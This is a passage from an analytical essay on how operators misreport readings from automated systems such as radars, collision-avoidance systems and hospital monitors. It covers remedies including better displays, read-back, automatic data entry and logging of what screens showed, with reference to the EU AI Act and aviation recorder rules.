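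Someone who relayed the display exactly would have reported five missile launches. Petrov was useful because he judged the warning against what else he knew. As Scharre describes, he called the operators of the ground radars, who saw nothing. This was weak evidence at first, because missiles from America would take many minutes to come within range of Soviet radars. He also said later that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. And if the odds of a real attack really were even, that wrongly reporting an attack would be worse than missing one was reason enough not to report it.

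Petrov's decision doesn't show that a human should always be in the loop. He set aside a machine's warning partly because it didn't fit his idea of how a war would begin. If the missiles had been real, historians might now use him as an example of scenario fulfillment. One good decision also can't show how often officers in his position would catch a false alarm, and nobody can measure how often they would dismiss a true one, because there has never been a real attack. A machine instructed to wait until satellites and radars agreed would have held back too, so the story supports using a second source of evidence at least as well as it supports using a human.

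The Patriot had the opposite problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot then fired on the battery and hit it. About a week later, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding reports that poor identification of friendly aircraft was central to these incidents, and that the fault had already appeared in training exercises. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

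People were in the loop here as well. Singer writes that they had only a few seconds to decide, while the British inquiry into the Tornado put it at about one minute. Either way, the crew had little evidence to check the system's classification against, so their power to veto it was of little use.

The board recommended more human involvement and control. Ding doubts that even experienced crews would have prevented much, given how little time and information they had. A simple calculation gives the board's recommendation some support. Ding counts the three incidents as a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements, although in one of them the F-16 fired. If a quarter of a system's recommendations to fire are wrong, and a person stops half of those, he reduces the number of mistakes as long as he blocks fewer than one in six of the correct ones. With a more accurate system, he could block only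 a much smaller share of the correct ones before he added more mistakes than he removed. But these incidents happened after the crews had had their chance to intervene, so they don't show how often the system's recommendations were wrong, and 12 engagements are too few to estimate any of the rates.

Some objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on error rates. *Robots and Respect* argues that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics usually admit, but that there is still something wrong with the practice. Someone who takes that view can accept every figure in this dispute and still want a person to decide.

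### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
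- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

These are mostly a judge's abilities. The article requires that overseers be able to interpret an output correctly, but not that they report it correctly to the next person. It also sets no minimum share of errors they must catch and no maximum share of correct outputs they may spoil. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. Showing whether people press a stop button at the right times would take an experiment, because a checklist can only confirm that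 the button exists.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Requiring both to agree reduces false action but increases false restraint. If each independently rejects 5% of true matches, together they block nearly 10%. That may well be justified when a false match could lead to the wrong person's arrest.

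How much protection the article gives depends on what "separately" means. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Even if they work in separate rooms, both can be misled by the same resemblance in the same blurry picture, and the article doesn't require either of them to have other evidence.

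The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. So it may not cover the police, whose uncorroborated matches have led to many of the known wrongful arrests.

### "Involved" in military decisions

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him at most length. Humans should "always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes, Bessent said, and AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". (He said "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

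He didn't define "involved" or "major". The first half of his statement covers any military decision and the second only major actions, so it is unclear whether a machine could fire on its own at a single drone. "Involved" could mean choosing the target, approving the machine's choice, or watching with a minute to object. He also didn't say whether the person must see the display or may rely on someone else's account of it. People were involved in one of these senses on the Vincennes, over Uruzgan and in the Patriot batteries.

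Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Some news reports have already changed the wording. The Reuters story by Lawder and Chiacu (2026), *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, stays close to Bessent's. Faisal's headline has humans staying "in control", and Udinmwen's has them "in charge", both much stronger than "involve". These headlines may be closer to China's account of the talks, which, according to a December 2026 article by Catherine Thorbecke, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

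## Displays and procedures that reduce misreporting

Bessent's announcement left open whether the person making a military decision must see the display or can rely on someone else's account of it. The captain of the Vincennes relied on such an account, and several changes proposed after the shootdown would have let him see the aircraft's altitude himself. Hospitals and air traffic controllers have tried other remedies that avoid copying or speech, or that check spoken messages.

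### Putting the reading in front of the decision-maker

The large screens on the Vincennes could not show altitude. In the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider this design so that they could. Admiral Crowe also wanted an indication such as "ascending" or "descending". After visiting a mock-up of the system, he wrote that a captain and his main assistants shouldn't have to keep shifting their attention between displays to find vital data.

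Crowe's addition matters because a single altitude doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing. To know that, someone who sees 12,000 feet has to remember that it was 11,000 three miles earlier. A word is probably safer than an arrow, which people can misunderstand. On Mrs Hale's monitor, the upward arrow means her heart rate is above the limit, not that it is rising.

Fogarty also asked the Navy to look for a way to make the range gate follow the selected aircraft. This might have prevented the F-14 identification. But in the first seconds after take-off, the airliner was at almost the same range as the military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, so a gate that followed the airliner would still have let in replies from both.

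An altitude on the large screen helps only if someone looks at it. The air adviser already had the altitude on his own console and didn't check it, and the captain was concentrating on the gunboats. But more people can see a large screen, so someone is more likely to notice a contradiction.

It is unclear whether the Navy ever made these changes in the form that Fogarty and Crowe proposed. The closest evidence is *A Decade of Prototype Displays* (Sunday and Duhon, 2001), which describes work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory's prototypes included a small panel that plotted the selected aircraft's altitude. They also let an operator point at any symbol to see brief details beside it on the map, without losing the aircraft already selected. The Navy passed the software to industry, and it became the basis for the displays in Baseline 6, a later version of Aegis.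 But the project began in 1987, the year before the Vincennes shootdown, and Sunday and Duhon don't present it as a response to that event.

The Navy started a research programme in response, called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's prototype display and an early test of it. The researchers first watched experienced teams use existing equipment in simulated missions. People confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. They also attached past events to the wrong aircraft and kept their first assessment of a threat despite later information. Several of the errors that investigators suspected on the Vincennes therefore also occurred in a simulator, where nobody's life was in danger.

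The prototype showed an aircraft's altitude history as a line, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. A later version added an arrow for the current trend. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions needed to believe it. The prototype didn't make decisions or hide data.

Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the prototype and two without. With the prototype, they identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario, but not late. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They spoke less overall and exchanged significantly less sensor data by voice.

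These results are encouraging, and fewer spoken altitudes should mean fewer chances to misreport one. But the test measured how often people spoke, so it doesn't show that misreports became rarer. The researchers were also testing their own design, and they couldn't separate the effects of the individual panels. The panel of evidence for and against was meant to counter fixation, and officers rated it as useful, but they looked more often at the panels showing an aircraft's data and movements. Someone who is already sure of an explanation has little reason to open a list of objections to it.

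Showing the source is much easier when the display is text or a document. The detective in Michael Williams's case could have attached the ShotSpotter report, with its 82-foot margin of error, instead of writing that it gave an "exact location". Mrs Hale's daughter could have forwarded the chatbot's whole answer to her brother.

### Taking out the copying

When a device sends its readings straight to the record, nobody can copy them wrongly. The table compares error rates for copying by hand with those for two partly or fully automatic systems. "Missing" means a reading never reached the record.

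| Source | How readings were entered | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazara and colleagues | By hand, on paper charts | 558 of 4,391 (13%) | 325 of 4,391 (7%) |
| *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors* | By hand, in a paper log | 98 of 4,441 (2%) | 608 of 5,049 (12%) |
| The same | By hand, in an electronic chart | 242 of 2,985 (8%) | 2,064 of 5,049 (41%) |
| *The effect of nursing participation in the design* | By hand, on paper | 35 of 500 (7%) | 78 of 500 (16%) |
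| The same | Electronic, with automatic monitor data | 7 of 450 (2%) | 16 of 450 (4%) |
| *Man vs machine in emergency medicine* | By hand | 5% | – |
| The same | Automatic | 2% | – |

The first three rows concern blood glucose, the next two intensive care records in a Chinese hospital, and the last two vital signs such as blood pressure and pulse. (The Chinese study gives its paper error rate as 7.5%, apparently because it divided the 35 wrong entries by the 465 right ones.)

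Replacing paper with a computer is not enough to prevent errors. The electronic chart in the third row of the table had the second-highest error rate and by far the most gaps, because staff still had to type the numbers in. In the Melbourne study, 302 of the wrong glucose values were off by enough to matter clinically, an average of more than one for each of the 250 hospital stays.

The Melbourne study can't provide an error rate for automatic entry because it treated the uploaded values as correct. *Man vs machine in emergency medicine* checked both methods against what an observer saw, and the difference in accuracy (95% versus 98%) was not statistically significant. The wide margins of error suggest that the sample was too small to detect a modest benefit.

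The clearest gain in that study was speed. Readings took an average of 7.7 minutes to reach the record when entered by hand and 0.6 minutes when entered automatically. (The paper gives the difference as 6.1 minutes, but its averages differ by 7.1.) In an emergency, a heart rate that was correct eight minutes ago can mislead a doctor as badly as a wrong one.

Automatic entry does not prevent staff from taking a reading under the wrong patient's name. Hazara and colleagues warn that staff can still make mistakes when they identify the patient to the meter. Comparing the numbers will not catch this error of source, because the meter and the chart agree.

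These studies do not show that every job needs automation. *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method* cites earlier work that found transcription error rates of 0.83% to 5% in clinical laboratories, depending partly on whether staff entered numbers or text. A small laboratory with an error rate near the low end of that range might do better to spend its money elsewhere.

### Sending the instruction without the pilot's voice

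Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to come too close, it gives each pilot an instruction, such as "climb" or "descend", called a *resolution advisory*. The two aircraft's systems coordinate these advisories so that the aircraft don't both climb or both descend. Unless the aircraft also transmits the advisory to the controller's screen (a *downlink*), the controller learns of it only from the pilot's radio report, which the pilot has to make while flying the manoeuvre.

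On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The controller had told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to the Russian crew to climb and one to the cargo crew to descend. After another seven seconds the controller, unaware of the advisories, repeated his instruction. The Russian crew followed it, so both aircraft descended. The Russian crew never reported their advisory. The cargo crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it began, but the controller, who was also handling another aircraft on a different frequency, didn't take it in.

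After the collision, the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL studied whether a downlink would help. According to the aviation journalist David Kaminski-Morrow, it found that controllers knew about an advisory before the aircraft had noticeably changed course in fewer than 40% of documented cases. With a downlink, they could detect 95% of advisories within seconds. A controller writing anonymously on a pilots' forum, ATC Watcher (2007), in *TCAS philosophies*, gives average delays from what appears to be the same research: about 29 seconds for a pilot's voice report and 9 for a downlink. (A downlink isn't instant, because a rotating radar can collect the advisory only when it sweeps past the aircraft.)

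That is a weak source for the exact figures, but a gap of 20 seconds would matter a great deal. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each would close by five nautical miles in that time:

900 nautical miles per hour × 20 / 3,600 hours = 5 nautical miles

Neither source gives a figure for how often pilots report the wrong instruction, so the argument for a downlink is that pilots sometimes report late or not at all.

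At Überlingen, a downlink with a nine-second delay would have reached the controller about two seconds after he repeated his instruction, leaving him about 27 seconds to take it back before the collision.

Even an instant downlink would sometimes reach the controller too late. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published in the month of the collision, describes a controller who was busy with another conflict and was late in telling a Boeing 737 to descend. A few seconds later, the oncoming aircraft's TCAS issued an advisory to descend as well. That aircraft's pilot reported the advisory immediately, but the controller had already told the 737 to do the opposite of what its own TCAS called for.

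ATC Watcher raises a legal objection to the display that doesn't depend on the exact delays. Under the international rules at the time, the controller remained responsible for keeping the aircraft apart until the pilot reported the advisory or left the assigned course. A controller who saw a downlinked "climb" would know that he shouldn't interfere, but might still be legally responsible if he did nothing. To fix this, regulators would have to change the rules before switching on the display.

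A downlink shows the advisory the pilot received, which may not match what the pilot is doing. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours to check whether pilots followed advisories. They classed only 38% of advisories as followed, and found that pilots ignored or flew against 58%. The controllers' federation IFATCA, describing the same study, puts manoeuvres in the opposite direction at 34%. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

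A controller who sees the TCAS advisory "climb" beside an aircraft and tells someone else "he's climbing" may be misreporting an accurate display. This is a good reason to label the advisory as an instruction and show it next to the aircraft's measured altitude. The risk of misreporting doesn't justify withholding the advisory, because a pilot who reports by voice is also relaying what TCAS ordered, which the aircraft may not yet be doing.

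### Reading the message back

The simplest check on a spoken message is a *read-back*, in which the listener repeats what they heard and the speaker corrects any mistake. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) monitored 822 phone calls from hospital laboratories and found 29 errors (3.5%) when staff asked the person receiving the result to repeat it. In aviation, Cardosi (1993) studied tapes from eight American control centres and found that fewer than 1% of controllers' messages led to a communication error.

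The speaker has to listen to the repetition, which is hard when several aircraft are waiting to talk. "Hearback" omissions, in which the speaker fails to check the repeated message, were the largest category (32%) in one EUROCONTROL breakdown of problems in incident reports. This figure is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't show how often controllers miss a wrong read-back.

Even a perfect read-back can't correct a misreading. If the nurse misreads 118 as 108 and tells the doctor "108", she repeats "108" and he says "correct". He compares her words with his belief about the display, and his belief is wrong. Suppose he misreads 3% of values, she mishears 3% of what he says, and read-back catches nine in ten of her mishearings. Ignoring the rare cases in which two errors cancel out, the share of wrong values she ends up with falls from 5.9% to 3.3%:

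Without read-back: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 5.9%

With read-back: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.1 ≈ 3.3%

Almost all of the remaining errors are his misreadings, and she may now trust them more because he has confirmed them. One small change that would help is for him to look at the monitor again while she repeats the number, so that he compares her words with the screen instead of with his memory. Crowe suggested something similar for the Vincennes. He accepted that nobody can double-check every report in battle, but thought that an officer should confirm the important ones, such as a descent reported just as the captain is about to fire.

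The table applies these remedies to the main explanations of what went wrong on the Vincennes, assuming that people would have used each remedy properly.

| Possible error | Altitude and trend on the large screen | Gate that follows the aircraft | Read-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from a parked aircraft assigned to the airliner | No help | Probably prevents it | No help |
| Coordinator calls out range; listeners take it for altitude | Exposes it | No help | Catches it, if they repeat "altitude" |
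| Coordinator mixes up range and altitude himself | Exposes it | No help | No help |
| Someone asks about the airliner's old track number, 4474 | Exposes it, if the altitude is beside the right symbol | No help | Helps only if the answer includes the range |

The last row refers to the Naval History and Heritage Command's preferred explanation, that the captain heard a true report about the wrong aircraft. Repeating "4474, descending" would have reinforced the mistake. If the answer had included the 110-mile range, it could have shown that this was a different aircraft, because the airliner was never more than 47 miles from the ship.

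A good report gives the source of the reading, the reading itself, and the speaker's interpretation, in that order. The radar example uses the values the system held for Flight 655.

| Part | Nurse | Radar operator |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Mrs Hale, bed 4, bedside monitor, ten past two." | "Track 4131, range 12 miles, from my read-out." |
| Reading | "Heart rate 118. The text says 'possible atrial fibrillation'." | "Altitude 12,000 feet. It was 11,000 at 15 miles." |
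| Judgement | "I think an electrode is loose, because she's sitting up and chatting. I haven't felt her pulse." | "I think it's an F-14, because of a military code four minutes ago. I haven't seen the code since." |

The evidence for this exact format is indirect. In the experiment by Graeber and colleagues, a one-line reminder to convey both a forecast and its reliability stopped speakers from dropping the reliability. Many hospitals already use a phone format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), which separates the facts from the caller's assessment but doesn't specifically prompt the caller to say which screen a number came from. Müller and colleagues (2018) reviewed 11 studies of SBAR and found significant improvements in eight of 26 patient outcomes, which is promising but far from conclusive.

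The full version would also take the radar operator about 15 seconds to say, and the captain of the Vincennes had perhaps 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and his decision. In an emergency, the operator can say "4131, 12,000 feet, climbing", which keeps the most important parts, and add the judgement when the circuit is next free.

### What these remedies cost

Every value added to a screen makes the others harder to find. Showing altitudes beside every symbol on the Vincennes's large screens might have obscured the one that mattered, and Crowe himself wanted a way to separate crucial information from the rest. In the TADMUS test, officers found panels of mostly text harder to use than those they could take in at a glance, and the list of alerts was among the hardest. Showing details only for the aircraft someone has selected or pointed at avoids most of the clutter,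 but people then have to select the right one.

Sending alarms straight to the decision-maker causes a worse problem, known as *alarm fatigue*. Drew and colleagues (2014) had experts check 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care monitors and found that 89% were false. A doctor who received every alarm on her phone would soon stop looking at them. A nurse who checks the patient first filters out most of the false ones, and that may be worth a few misreported numbers. Bypassing the nurse makes more sense for readings the doctor has asked to see than for alarms that interrupt her.

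Automatic entry also omits context a person would have added, such as a note that the surgeon was leaning on the blood pressure cuff. The record system should let staff attach such comments to a reading but not replace the number.

Automation can spread a machine's mistakes faster than a person would. If Mrs Hale's monitor freezes for an hour, a nurse who charts her heart rate hourly will copy one false value, and may notice at her bedside that the screen hasn't changed. A system that uploads a reading every minute will add 60 false values to her record, and any doctor who opens the record will see an unusually steady heart rate. Software could flag the repetition if someone programmed it to, because a real heart rate varies from minute to minute.

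## Logs that record both the display and the report

A doctor who opens Mrs Hale's record and finds 60 identical heart rates knows what the system stored, but not whether the nurse's screen showed the same number or what he told a colleague about it. The Vincennes investigators had much better records and still couldn't explain why the crew reported a descent.

### What the Vincennes tapes missed

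The *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* drew on tapes from the computers that ran the ship's radar, tactical picture and weapons. Consoles always displayed the same types of values for a selected aircraft, so analysts could work out most operators' read-outs from the aircraft each operator had selected. The tapes also recorded button presses. In the two minutes before the captain turned the firing key, the missile supervisor entered more than 20 requests to assign a missile-guidance radar to the airliner. The system rejected them because nobody had authorised the assignment.

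| What an investigator needs | What the Vincennes recorded | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system's data | Radar tracks; transponder codes matched to a track | Codes the system never matched to a track, apparently including 1100 |
| Each person's screen | Most operators' read-outs, worked out from their selections | Consoles of the captain, his air adviser and the tactical action officer |
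| What people said | Radio circuits, on a 19-channel recorder and a portable one | Internal circuits 15 and 16, where the crew called out altitudes |
| What people did | Most operators' button presses | Most actions of the same three officers |

A fragment of the crew's conversation survived by accident in the recording of one of the last radio warnings to the airliner. A voice in the background mentions a "Standard missile", the type the ship was about to fire.

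A recording of the internal circuits could have settled much of the argument about the descent. If the coordinator said "eleven" when the aircraft was 11 miles away and above 12,000 feet, he was probably giving its range. If somebody asked about track 4474, the reused track number is a much better explanation.

The recordings also need synchronized clocks. Fogarty's team combined the tapes with handwritten logs and testimony, and warned that it had estimated some times and might have put events in the wrong order. The airliner was climbing at about 26 feet per second just before the missiles hit. If the clock on a voice recording had been off by 30 seconds, an accurate altitude report would have looked wrong by almost 800 feet.

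To locate a misreport, investigators need a log that records the system's data, what each person's screen showed, what people said and what they did, all timestamped by the same clock. The record of each screen is the *display log*. Even a perfect display log shows only what a person could have read, not whether they looked.

### One AI recommendation, field by field

Suppose Mrs Hale's hospital adds an AI system that reads heart tracings and recommends what to do next. A useful log entry for one recommendation might look like this.

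| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Rhythm classifier, version 4.2.1 |
| Input | Copy of the tracing from bed 4, 02:08:30 to 02:09:30 |
| Exact output, 02:09:41 | "Possible atrial fibrillation (62%). Poor signal: check electrodes. Record a full tracing before treatment." |
| Displayed view, 02:09:43 to 02:10:52 | Nurses' station, screen 2: "Possible atrial fibrillation (62%)". The rest was behind a "More" button that nobody pressed |
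| Viewer | Night nurse, logged in with his badge |
| Report, 02:10:31 | By phone to the doctor on call: "The software says bed 4 is in atrial fibrillation." |
| Action, 02:12:05 | Doctor prescribes a drug to slow the heart |
| Later check, 02:40:10 | Nurse replaces a loose electrode; heart rate now reads 84 |

Comparing each field with the next tests a different part of the chain. The input doesn't match the later check, so the first fault was in the equipment. The displayed view omits two sentences of the output, which is the screen designer's mistake. The nurse left "possible" and "62%" out of his report, though both were on his screen, so he misreported the certainty. The doctor then prescribed a drug based on one phone call, and reviewers can ask whether she should have.

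Most AI logs would hold only the first three fields. From those, a reviewer would see that the system recommended checking the electrodes and that the nurse didn't check them for half an hour. She might well conclude that he had ignored a warning. The displayed view shows that he misreported what was on his screen, but also that the warning never appeared there, so he didn't commit the more serious fault of ignoring it.

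The log entry has to include the exact output because nobody can reliably recreate it later. Running the model again may give a different answer, and the provider may have replaced the model in the meantime. The entry also has to record what the screen looked like, since a software update can move a warning behind a button.

Storing screens takes space, but not an impossible amount. One 200-kilobyte image per second comes to 8.6 gigabytes for a 12-hour shift:

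43,200 seconds × 200 kilobytes ≈ 8.6 gigabytes

If the software saves an image only when the screen changes, 500 changes in a shift take up 0.1 gigabytes. A heart monitor's display changes every few seconds, so storing the displayed numbers and layout makes more sense than storing whole images.

A hospital with a few thousand such entries could also measure how often its staff misreport correct outputs, a rate that is rarely known outside experiments.

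### The campaign for cockpit image recorders

Airliners already record most of the kinds of data the Vincennes recorded. A flight data recorder stores measurements and many control settings. Airliners also have a voice recorder, which stores what the pilots say, but investigators usually have to infer what the pilots' screens showed.

In 2000, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require image recorders in cockpits. According to The Air Current, the NTSB's chairman wrote to the FAA while the board was in dispute with Egypt over whether a co-pilot had deliberately crashed EgyptAir Flight 990. The board renewed the request in 2015, for both new and existing airliners. The NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, last updated in 2024, reports that the FAA has not required image recorders in airliner cockpits.

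Canada's investigators made a similar recommendation in 2003, after a fire brought down Swissair Flight 111 and killed all 229 people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026) describes the response. The equipment was not the main obstacle, since in a test that began in 2005, the FAA and the NTSB filmed the cockpit of a small aircraft and recovered more than 50 of the measurements that a flight data recorder stores, although the test exposed several weaknesses. Technical standards followed, but no major aviation authority has made image recorders compulsory in airliners. The Canadian board closed its file in March 2026. It still thinks the recorders would substantially help investigators, but it rates the remaining risk as low because investigators have other recordings to work from.

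Pilots object to cockpit cameras partly because they don't like being filmed at work. "You always see the glass lens," a spokesman for American Airlines' pilots says in HeraldNet's *pilots fight cockpit cameras*. The largest pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, also argues that investigators can misinterpret video. One Mile at a Time's *NTSB & Pilots At Odds Over Cockpit Video Recorders* quotes the union's warning that images may "lead investigators away from accurate conclusions". The union also argues that airlines would do more good by spending the money on recording more and better data.

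The union's most serious objection is about trust. It says pilots accepted voice recorders in the 1960s on promises about how the tapes would be used, and that those promises were later broken. Flying's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours* reports that some pilots still fear recordings could cost them their licences. The FAA told FlightGlobal that video recorders raise privacy and security concerns that nobody has adequately addressed. In January 2025, an FAA committee recognised the value of the images but wanted legal guarantees that only accident investigators would use them. It also worried about crashes in countries that might use the images to punish crews.

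The FAA did adopt the NTSB's proposal to extend voice recordings to 25 hours, according to the board's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. Regulators seem more willing to lengthen a recording that pilots are already used to than to introduce a new kind.

Software can log a display without a camera pointed at anyone, by copying what the screens show and recording the position of each switch. This also addresses much of the complaint about blurry or misleading video. The FAA said in Insurance Journal's *We’re too low! We’re too low! We’re too low!* (2022) that it was helping to define such "screen-capture" systems internationally.

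The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, now requires a recording of what electronic displays showed the crew and how the crew operated switches and selectors, according to its *Manual on Flight Crew-Machine Interface Recordings*. ICAO's council adopted the provisions in 2018, according to standart.aero, which sells aviation standards. They appear to cover only new designs of large aircraft, and national authorities still have to put them into their own law, so most airliners will fly without such recordings for many years. Recording the displays also does not reduce the fear of punishment, and a pilot who misread a display may object more to a clear recording of it than to a blurry one.

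### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor how it works. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers and also requires them to monitor the system's operation.

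The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed all three to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The rules on human oversight take effect on the same dates.

None of the three explicitly requires a record of what the user saw. The closest is a special rule in Article 12 for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. The logs would show who checked a match, but not whether the screen showed that person one face or several hundred, or what that person then told a colleague.

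A regulator could argue that Article 12 covers whether a warning appeared on screen, because a hidden warning creates a risk. But a provider that stored every output and no record of what the screen showed would have a good case that it had complied, even though its log would make the nurse in the example above look careless.

The six-month minimum is also short. In the St. Louis case, a judge rejected the identification of Christopher Gatlin more than two years after the face search. A European police force that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them long before then.

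A technical standard could fill some of these gaps. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was in draft in 2025. Its published summary covers event logging in AI systems but doesn't mention users' screens. For now, ICAO's rule for cockpits is clearer on this point than European law is for AI.

### Checking people's reports against the system's data

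Once an organisation has both records, software can compare them before anyone acts. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 students who played a computer game loosely based on a hospital ward. Each student had 10 minutes to fetch medicines and carry messages for five patients, interrupted halfway through by a memory game. They then had five minutes to write a handover for somebody who had never seen the game.

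The game also kept its own log (telemetry) of the player's movements, pickups and deliveries. By design, it left out what the characters said, so each source had information the other lacked. The researchers' program broke both accounts into separate facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1". It marked each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict, and removed facts that later events had made outdated. A large language model then wrote a new handover from the result.

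The researchers scored each handover by how much searching it would save the next player and how much its false statements would add. The scores are roughly in units of search effort.

| Handover | Median cost of false information |
|---|---|
| Student's own report | 135.67 |
| Telemetry only | 0 |
| Both, compared fact by fact | 45.67 |
| Both, summarised directly by a language model | 180 |

The comparison removed about two-thirds of the false information. Most of the rest came from students misremembering details that couldn't be checked against the telemetry. The combined handover saved a median of 549 units of searching, compared with 159 for the students' own reports. This was also more than telemetry alone saved.

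However, telemetry alone did better than the combined handover on an overall score that penalized a false statement three times as heavily as missing information. The researchers treat this score as descriptive because they chose the weight of three themselves, but it shows that adding a person's account is worthwhile only if false information isn't too harmful. The scoring also gave no credit for advice, such as which patients to see first, which made up about 35% of the clauses in the students' reports.

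The direct summary was the worst of the four because GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, kept the students' mistakes and added more of its own. When Bishop and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the direct summary did at least as well as the fact-by-fact method, although they still describe this as untested in their discussion section. Comparing facts separately is now useful less for accuracy than for showing which source each fact came from.

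The study has other limits. No second player used the handovers, so the savings are estimates. The telemetry was always correct, which a real hospital can't assume. The program tracked conflicts, but the finished handovers didn't flag them for the reader. A display log might have helped with the students' remaining errors. The characters' requests presumably appeared on the player's screen, so a screen recording would have captured what the telemetry left out.

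### Warning people while there is still time

Software could also compare the operator's report with the display in real time. If an operator says "descending" while the system shows the aircraft climbing, a simple alert could show both on the captain's screen before he fires.

An experienced captain might reasonably say that about such alerts, because most of them could easily be false.

Suppose a crew makes 1,000 spoken reports in a shift and 10 are wrong. The software catches nine of those, but it also flags 5% of the 990 correct ones, or about 50. The share of alerts that are real is:

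9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

For half the alerts to be real, the software could flag no more than nine correct reports, or 0.9% of them. That would be hard on a noisy circuit, where speech recognition makes mistakes and readings change while people are talking. The software would also flag some people who rightly contradict the display, such as a nurse who feels Mrs Hale's pulse and reports 84 while the monitor wrongly shows 118.

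Designers can avoid many false alarms by ignoring small differences. On the Vincennes, a 10-second-old report would have been off by about 260 feet, so a 1,000-foot threshold would have excluded it and still flagged the report of 7,800 feet. Designers can also limit alerts to claims that could trigger something irreversible. An alert that reads "Reported descending; radar shows climbing" leaves the captain to work out which is wrong, while "operator error" would mislead him whenever the radar was at fault.

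Alerts can also fail silently. The Vincennes had an automatic warning for aircraft approaching at distances of 15 to 30 miles. Flight 655 flew through that range, but Fogarty found that no target set off an alert during the engagement, and his published report doesn't explain why.

### Privacy, lawsuits and hindsight

A log of screens and phone calls on a hospital ward would contain private information about patients and a minute-by-minute record of how staff work. If nurses expect managers to search it for small mistakes, they may move difficult conversations to the corridor, and the log will miss the reports that matter most. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording only the screens and calls that involve an AI recommendation, and by opening entries only after an incident or for a random audit. Pilots' experience with voice recorders suggests that staff will want these limits written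 into law, because a later manager can drop limits that were only promised.

The legal risk is greatest in radiology, where AI software marks suspicious spots on scans and a radiologist decides which ones matter. If she dismisses a mark that turns out to be cancer, a stored copy of the mark is powerful evidence against her. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. The share who sided with the patient was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it. Jurors tended to be more lenient if they learned the software's error rates.

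On balance, a hospital should keep the software's marks after the radiologist has finished, along with a short reason for each dismissal and the software's error rates. Deleting the marks would protect her in the cases where she was wrong, but it would also destroy the evidence that she is usually right. Suppose the software marks 100 scans, only 10 of which show cancer, and she dismisses 91 marks, 90 of them correctly. With a full log, her lawyer can show that 99% of her dismissals were right. Without it, the jury hears only about the one she got wrong. Deletion also prevents the hospital from finding out whether its software or its radiologists are getting worse.

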